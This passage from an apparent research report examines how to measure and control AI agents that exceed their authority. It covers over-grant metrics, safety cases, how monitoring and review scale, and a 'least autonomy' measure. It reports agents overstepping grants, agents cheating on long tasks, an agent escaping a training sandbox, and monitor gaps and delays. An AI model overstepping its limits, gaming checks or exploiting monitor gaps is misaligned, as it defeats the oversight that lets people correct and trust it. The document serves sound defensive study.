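over-grant = |*C* \ *M*| / |*C* ∪ *M*|,

where the vertical bars count the effects in a set. If the assistant's grant allows 50 effects, the assistant used 20, and 18 would have been enough, it used 40% of the grant and the over-grant is 32/50, or 64%.

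The share used is easy to misread because an agent can raise it by reading records it doesn't need. Over-grant avoids that problem, but finding *M* requires searching the possible plans for the task, and Wei and Xiong accept that the search will sometimes give only a bound. Both measures also count each kind of effect once, so permission to pay any account counts the same as permission to read one more quote. The company should separately list the few enabled effects that could do serious damage.

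The company can test what the assistant's permissions allow without waiting for it to misbehave. Using the assistant's own credentials, an engineer would try to pay an unlisted test account, email a dummy contract to an outside address, and place two orders at once that together exceed the limit. If an attempt succeeds, the assistant could do the same, even if it has never tried. To argue that the assistant won't pay an unlisted account, the company can show that a check refuses such accounts and that every path to payment passes through it, instead of running 30,000 clean trials.

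The two kinds of measurement are most useful together. Suppose 300 clean trials can't rule out as many as 100 unauthorized orders a month, and an enforcement point limits each order without a manager's approval to $500. Those orders could cost at most about $50,000 a month. The loss from a leaked contract has no such limit, so the company should concentrate on removing the agent's ability to leak contracts.

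### Putting the argument in writing

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Aviation, rail and nuclear engineers have long written them. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides a case into claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a statement that can be true or false, evidence is a fact that bears on it, and an argument explains why the evidence supports the claim.

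For the purchasing assistant, the main claim might be that unauthorized actions will cost less than $5,000 a month on average. One supporting claim would be that the assistant cannot pay an unlisted account, and the evidence would be the engineer's direct attempts to make such a payment. Another would be that it rarely sends a contract to the wrong person, and the evidence would be a set of clean trials. A reviewer can then challenge a specific step. For example, if "rarely" means less than once a month, 300 clean trials are too few to support the second claim.

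Lee and colleagues explain why the traditional method doesn't transfer easily to AI. An aircraft's engineers specify its behaviour in advance, and the design stays mostly fixed between certifications. Developers often discover what an AI model can do only after training it, and an outside vendor may update it in ways the user doesn't control. The case therefore has to be updated along with the system, and Lee and colleagues propose linking the case's claims to live measurements.

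They also describe arguments that compare an AI system with whatever it replaces. This could suit the purchasing company, which may care less about an absolute number than about whether the assistant oversteps more often than its staff do. But the company would need a measured rate for its staff. Lee and colleagues also point out that the existing human or automated systems used as baselines were often never formally certified, so being no worse than them could turn out to be a low standard.

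A safety case is useful mainly because whoever writes it has to state assumptions such as "the two checks fail independently", so readers can ask for the evidence. It can't supply that evidence if the data are missing.

### What insurers would need to know

Insurers record the cost of the losses they pay for, so their claims could inform the impact figure, but it is unclear whether any insurer has enough claims involving AI agents to be useful. None of the five methods uses such claims. Chen, who borrows the most from insurance, notes that research on cyber insurance already has to deal with scarce data and studies a firm's losses over a period instead of the cost of single actions.

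Insurance claims would be an incomplete record of losses even if insurers had many of them. A company whose policy has a $10,000 deductible has no reason to report a $2,000 mistake. A supplier that learns a rival's prices may bargain harder for years, yet no one would have a bill to claim for. Claims files also don't record the actions that went well, so insurers can't calculate a loss rate per action. Public incident reports have the same limitation.

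Losses may also occur together. If a thousand customers use the same model and an update makes it worse at checking payees, many of them could file claims in the same week. A year without losses across those customers would be much weaker evidence than a thousand independent years without losses, for the same reason that repeated runs of one task count for less.

An insurer could start to fix this by writing policies that require each customer to report the number of consequential actions by type, the model version, the limits in force, and every overstep found, including those that caused no loss. With a few years of such reports, it could estimate losses per 10,000 payments and compare customers who have a given control with those who don't. Careful companies probably buy more controls, so the comparison would overstate how well the controls work unless the insurer also gave a new control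 to randomly chosen customers, perhaps in exchange for a lower premium.

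## Whether controls keep pace as agents work longer and in larger teams

Suppose the purchasing assistant does well, and a year later the company runs thirty agents instead of three. They take 100,000 consequential actions a month instead of 10,000, but the manager, the policy and the enforcement points stay the same. Four measures indicate whether those controls are keeping pace: the share of actions that anyone reviews, how quickly the company notices an overstep compared with how quickly the overstep takes effect, how long it takes to withdraw an agent's authority, and how often agents overstep as their tasks get longer.

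### What growth does to fixed controls

If a careful check takes 30 seconds, reviewing 10,000 actions a month takes 83 hours, about half of a full-time job. Reviewing 100,000 takes 833 hours, the work of about five full-time reviewers. The table shows what else changes if the controls stay as they are.

| Quantity | 3 agents, 10,000 actions | 30 agents, 100,000 actions |
|---|---|---|
| Share of actions one full-time reviewer can check | All | 20% |
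| Actions taken during a one-hour response to an alert | 14 | 137 |
| Chance that a withdrawal misses at least one agent, if it misses each with a 1% chance | 3% | 26% |
| Unauthorized attempts, at one in a thousand | 10 | 100 |

The last row assumes that agents overstep at the same rate after the expansion, which nobody has tested for long tasks. The monthly number of oversteps would hold steady only if the rate fell as fast as the volume grew. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra seriously misbehaved in coding work about half as often as its predecessor. An improvement of that size would still leave the company with five times as many oversteps as before. A company that buys ten times as much packaging might accept a proportional increase in small mistakes, but probably not in leaked contracts.

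A response to an alert prevents harm only if

*T*(detect) + *T*(stop) < *T*(effect),

where the three terms are the times needed to notice the action, to stop it, and for it to take effect. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives targets for the company's own research systems. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring picks up something concerning. For the most serious alerts, staff then have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false, and otherwise they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene.

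Nearly all of that hour therefore goes to noticing the problem and deciding how to respond. An hour is soon enough to cancel an order that ships the next morning, but too late to stop an email. Responses can also be slower than the targets. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) reports on an agent that reached the internet from a training sandbox in September.

### How much autonomy people give agents

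The best public data on autonomy in ordinary use come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), which studied millions of interactions with Claude Code and with agents that customers had built on Anthropic's models. For Claude Code, it measured how long the agent works before it finishes, asks a question, or gets interrupted. The median was about 45 seconds and hardly changed. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in autumn 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat.

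The growth was smooth across model releases, so greater capability probably doesn't explain all of it. Anthropic suggests that experienced users came to trust the tool and gave it more ambitious work. The later decline may have happened because the user base doubled between January and mid-February and because people returned from holiday projects to narrower tasks at work.

People also supervised Claude Code differently as they gained experience. Those with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, which rose to more than 40% by 750 sessions. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of the agent's turns to about 9%. Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving each step to watching and stepping in when needed.

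That interpretation is plausible, but the interruptions provide little evidence that users were enforcing limits on the agent's authority. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), and next most often because the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Anthropic's list of common reasons does not include the agent acting outside its authority. Experienced users may also interrupt more because they take on harder tasks.

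Data from customers' agents are more worrying. Humans were involved in some way in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex tasks, whose limits are hardest to state. Both figures are probably too high, because the model that classified the calls sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none.

Anthropic also estimated that only 0.8% of tool calls were irreversible. At that rate, the purchasing assistant would take 80 irreversible actions a month, which a manager could review in 40 minutes. But nearly half the calls in the sample came from software engineering, where developers can undo most changes. An assistant that emails suppliers all day would take far more than 80 irreversible actions a month, since Anthropic gives emailing a customer as an example.

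The study's data end in early 2026, before Anthropic made a classifier the default approver in Claude Code. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives more recent figures for the company's researchers, who are among the heaviest users of agents. Until June, agents in OpenAI's research organization worked less in total than people did. By mid-August, they worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. At that rate, a researcher who spent two hours a day supervising would have less than five minutes for each hour of agent work.

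Use of coding agents has kept growing. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* measures usage by what it would cost at OpenAI's public prices. Spending doesn't measure the number of actions, because a more expensive model can do the same work in fewer steps. But if spending keeps doubling every month, no plausible change in prices would let a fixed number of reviewers keep up for long.

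### Longer tasks and more agents

METR measures a model's capability by its time horizon, the length of task it can complete with a given probability, measured in hours of skilled human work. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR estimated that the best public models in early 2026 had a time horizon of about 12 hours at a 50% success rate, but only about 1.5 hours at 80%. METR thought the companies' internal models probably had horizons of 16 hours or more at 50% and 3 to 4 hours at 80%.

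Estimates for long tasks are imprecise. The 12-hour figure has a range of 5 to 61 hours, and the suite METR introduced in January had only 31 tasks of eight hours or more. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about that update, puts recent growth at about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024, but predicts a slowdown in 2026 or 2027. At the tenfold rate, time horizons double about every three and a half months, so models released since then probably score well above these figures.

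A time horizon measures how difficult tasks are for people, not how long an agent runs or whether it respects its limits. But when METR reviewed runs scored as successes on tasks longer than eight hours, it judged at least 16% of them illegitimate. If agents can pass long tasks by cheating, a rising success rate partly reflects rule-breaking.

OpenAI's later figures concern real work. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents completed, without help, 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of tasks that involved writing code to serve models. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) gives the overall figure for March as 23%.

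This progress also means fewer unplanned checks on what agents do. When an agent gets stuck, someone looks at what it has been doing and may notice that it overstepped. In March, about 77% of these tasks failed or needed a person, compared with 54% in October. A company whose agents rarely get stuck will have to schedule these inspections.

The number of agents can grow quickly too. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run them rose 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity rose 2.6-fold (Li, *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*). If use grew as fast as the capacity to run agents, the rate of oversteps would have to fall by 78% a year to keep their number the same.

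Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, calculate that hardware produced over two years could run enough top-tier agents to match the working hours of 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. One hour of review for every hundred hours of that work would require 1.4 million to 7 million full-time reviewers. Li and Bye are unsure there will be demand for so many agents, so these figures are upper limits on what controls would have to handle.

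### Automating the checks

Checks by ordinary software take very little time. At the median delay Nian and colleagues measured, checking and recording 100,000 actions a month adds about 14 minutes, whereas human review would take 833 hours.

Monitoring with a language model takes more computation, but the amount grows only in proportion to the work monitored. OpenAI estimates that its expanded monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computation it monitors. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* notes that the company did not disclose what share of its total computation it monitors, so outsiders cannot calculate the total added computation.

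A company can monitor nearly all of one kind of agent traffic and still have a large gap elsewhere. IT Brief Australia reports that less than 0.1% of the traffic from OpenAI's internal coding agents escaped monitoring. But until this summer, OpenAI did not monitor all its training and other model runs that used tools.

Detection delays can also grow as agents work longer. According to Blockchain News, the monitor for coding agents reviewed each interaction within 30 minutes of its completion. If an interaction lasts eight hours, an unauthorized action in the first minute could go unnoticed for about eight and a half hours. OpenAI's newer system avoids this by running its first detectors as the model produces text.

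Automation saves the most labour when the limits are clear. Suppose a classifier screens the company's 100,000 actions and a person spends five minutes on each one it flags. At the error rates Anthropic measured on ordinary work, the classifier would flag about 480 actions, which would take 40 hours to review, and miss 17 of the 100 oversteps. At the rates Ji and colleagues found with deliberately vague requests, it would flag about 20,000 actions, enough work for ten full-time reviewers, and miss 81 of the oversteps. The classifier is the same in both cases, so the company would save more by writing clearer grants than by hiring reviewers.

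People would then see only the actions the classifier flags and wouldn't know what it missed. To check, reviewers could examine a random 300 unflagged actions each month, which would take two and a half hours regardless of the total number of actions. But by the rule of three, even if they found no oversteps in the sample, there could still be as many as about 1,000 among 100,000 actions. A company that wants to cap the total number of oversteps would therefore need a larger sample as the number of actions grows.

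### Reviewing plans and results

People can also review larger pieces of work. Osmani's *Agentic Autonomy Levels* describes setups in which software keeps several agents working through a backlog of tasks and a person steps in only when something fails, which is called "management by exception." OpenAI argued in July that monitoring individual actions is no longer enough for models that run for hours, days or weeks, and that safety controls have to evaluate the whole run.

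If the company's 100,000 actions made up 2,000 jobs of 50 actions each, reviewing each job's plan for five minutes would take 167 hours a month. One reviewer could do this instead of five. The review may also be better, since Claude Code's users rejected plans far more often than permission requests.

But the agent may not follow the plan the reviewer saw. OpenAI found that over half of its agents' successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention. Some of those interventions were surely trivial, but a plan that needs correcting halfway through is a weak basis for authorizing the rest of the work. The company using the agent could require a new review whenever the agent tries to use a supplier, recipient or amount that the approved plan doesn't mention. Ordinary software can detect those changes, as Progent does when it distinguishes updates that expand a policy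 from those that narrow it.

Reviewing results works for reversible actions, but the reviewer has to check more than whether the agent completed the task. In AuthorizationBench, agents overstepped about as often in completed tasks as in failed ones. A manager who checks only that 500 boxes arrived at a good price would not see that the assistant overstepped by showing a supplier a contract to get that price.

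### Limiting autonomy itself

A company could instead limit how much its agents can do in combination. Parisel (2026) argues in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* that least privilege is insufficient for agents because permissions that look harmless individually may be dangerous when several agents' permissions are combined.

Parisel starts by measuring how far apart two actions are in an organization. Imagine the company's resources arranged as a tree, with the whole company at the top, then divisions, departments and teams. The distance between actions *a* and *b*, which Parisel calls the blast radius, is

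*d*(*a*, *b*) = *F* × 2^−(2*D* + 1),

where *D* is the depth of the smallest unit that contains both resources, and *F* runs from 1 for ordinary resources to 2 for the most sensitive. In Parisel's invented enterprise, two sensitive resources in the same finance team are about 0.014 apart. One in finance and one in engineering are about 0.22 apart, and one in compliance and one in legal are 0.875 apart.

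The next step is to map which agents can influence which others. Agent *U* may influence agent *V* if *U* can write something that *V* reads, or if the two can exchange messages. The map includes this link only if the largest distance between their relevant actions reaches a threshold *θ*, which the company chooses. An agent's effective autonomy is then

ℰ(*U*) = the union of *A*(*V*) over *U* itself and every agent *V* that *U* can reach through such links,

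where *A*(*V*) is the set of actions assigned to *V*. This resembles Miller and Shapiro's distinction between permission and authority, applied to a whole team.

A system satisfies least autonomy if it meets three conditions. First, no two actions in any agent's effective autonomy can be further apart than a budget *τ*. Second, someone must have explicitly authorized every link. Third, agents must not be able to combine in forbidden ways. For example, an agent that requests a release must not be able to influence the agent that decides on it.

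Parisel's example sets *θ* at about 0.22 and *τ* at 0.5. One agent can write audit evidence and read legal documents, which are 0.875 apart, so it exceeds the budget on its own. Elsewhere, an agent seeking a release writes to an evidence queue that is read by the agent deciding on the release. Both permissions look ordinary, and separate reviews of the two agents could easily approve them.

The measure would help the purchasing company less than this example suggests. Supplier contracts and supplier email both belong to the purchasing department, so they are close together in the tree, and the measure would rate the price leak as minor. Parisel leaves such local problems to ordinary least privilege. Distance in an organization chart is also a poor measure of harm, because one team can hold both the payee list and the power to pay.

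A computer can calculate the links easily. For *n* agents with *m* actions each, it compares at most *n*(*n* − 1)*m*² pairs of actions, or about two million for thirty agents with 50 actions each. Authorizing the links is harder, because people have to decide which ones to allow. When the company went from three agents to thirty, its actions grew tenfold, but the possible links, counting each direction separately, grew 145-fold, from 6 to 870.

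The company could cut the number to 58 by letting the other 29 agents communicate only with the assistant. But Parisel counts messages as influence in both directions, since a reply can carry a planted instruction. If every link reached the threshold, each agent could still influence all the others through the assistant, and its effective autonomy would include everything the team can do. The company could reduce that only by splitting the team into groups that share nothing or by restricting what each agent can do.

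Parisel offers a design procedure and a worked example but does not report a trial in a working company. The measure of effective autonomy also ignores time, so an agent that runs for a minute scores the same as one that runs for a month with the same permissions. A company worried about long tasks would need separate limits on running time, spending or the number of actions between reviews. These limits are easy to enforce, and the company can easily see how much work they leave unfinished.

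### Which controls scale

Controls seem most likely to keep pace when they set limits that software can check exactly. A $200,000 limit on total purchases works as well for thirty agents as for three, provided they all use the same shared record. A list of permitted bank accounts is as effective on the hundred-thousandth payment as on the first. More capable agents don't weaken such a control unless they find a way around the enforcement point, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face did with OpenAI's.

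Controls that interpret a request are more likely to fall behind. El Helou and colleagues' model made more mistakes as tasks needed more tools, and longer jobs generally need more tools and involve more parties. Most of the violations Yang, Zhou and colleagues recorded broke unstated rules, and a manager who delegates a month of work will leave more rules unstated than one who delegates a single order.

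Better models might offset this by understanding unstated limits. But in the same tests, stating the limits improved the checkers' judgements, while using a stronger model did not. For now, a growing company should assume that its spending caps will hold but its judgements of scope will get worse. It should turn as many of those judgements as possible into fixed limits before it adds agents.

### Holding the controls fixed

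Nobody has measured how the same set of controls performs as the agents change. OpenAI compared its models without varying the length of the task or the size of the team. Anthropic's study followed real use, in which the models, the users, their tasks and the product all changed at once.

A direct experiment would run agents in a simulated company, keeping the policy, the enforcement points, the classifier and the number of reviewer hours the same. It would vary the model (three successive generations), the length of the job (10, 100 or 1,000 actions) and the number of agents (1, 10 or 100), testing all 27 combinations. Each combination would include forbidden shortcuts at random points, at the same rate per action, so that longer jobs don't look worse merely because they offer more chances to take one.

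For each condition, the researchers would record how often agents attempted a shortcut, what share of those attempts took effect, how long they took to detect, how many actions agents took after their authority was withdrawn, and how much authorized work the controls blocked. They should repeat some conditions with reviewer hours increased in proportion to the work. The company needs more staff if the added hours restore the original results, and different controls if they don't.

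Varying all three factors together greatly reduces the testing needed, because every run provides evidence about each of them. About 6,900 independent opportunities to overstep, 2,300 at each level, could distinguish an overstep rate of 1% from one of 2%. Finding out whether long jobs are especially risky in large teams would take many more.

Large teams would cost the most to test. Agents that share a channel copy one another, so a hundred agents taking the same shortcut may amount to a single failure, and the researchers would have to count teams instead of agents. They could start with single agents and teams of ten, then add teams of a hundred only if the rate differed between the first two. Developers are best placed to run this experiment because they can still run older models. They should do it before a release, while they can change the default limits on how long an agent works and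 how many helpers it may start.
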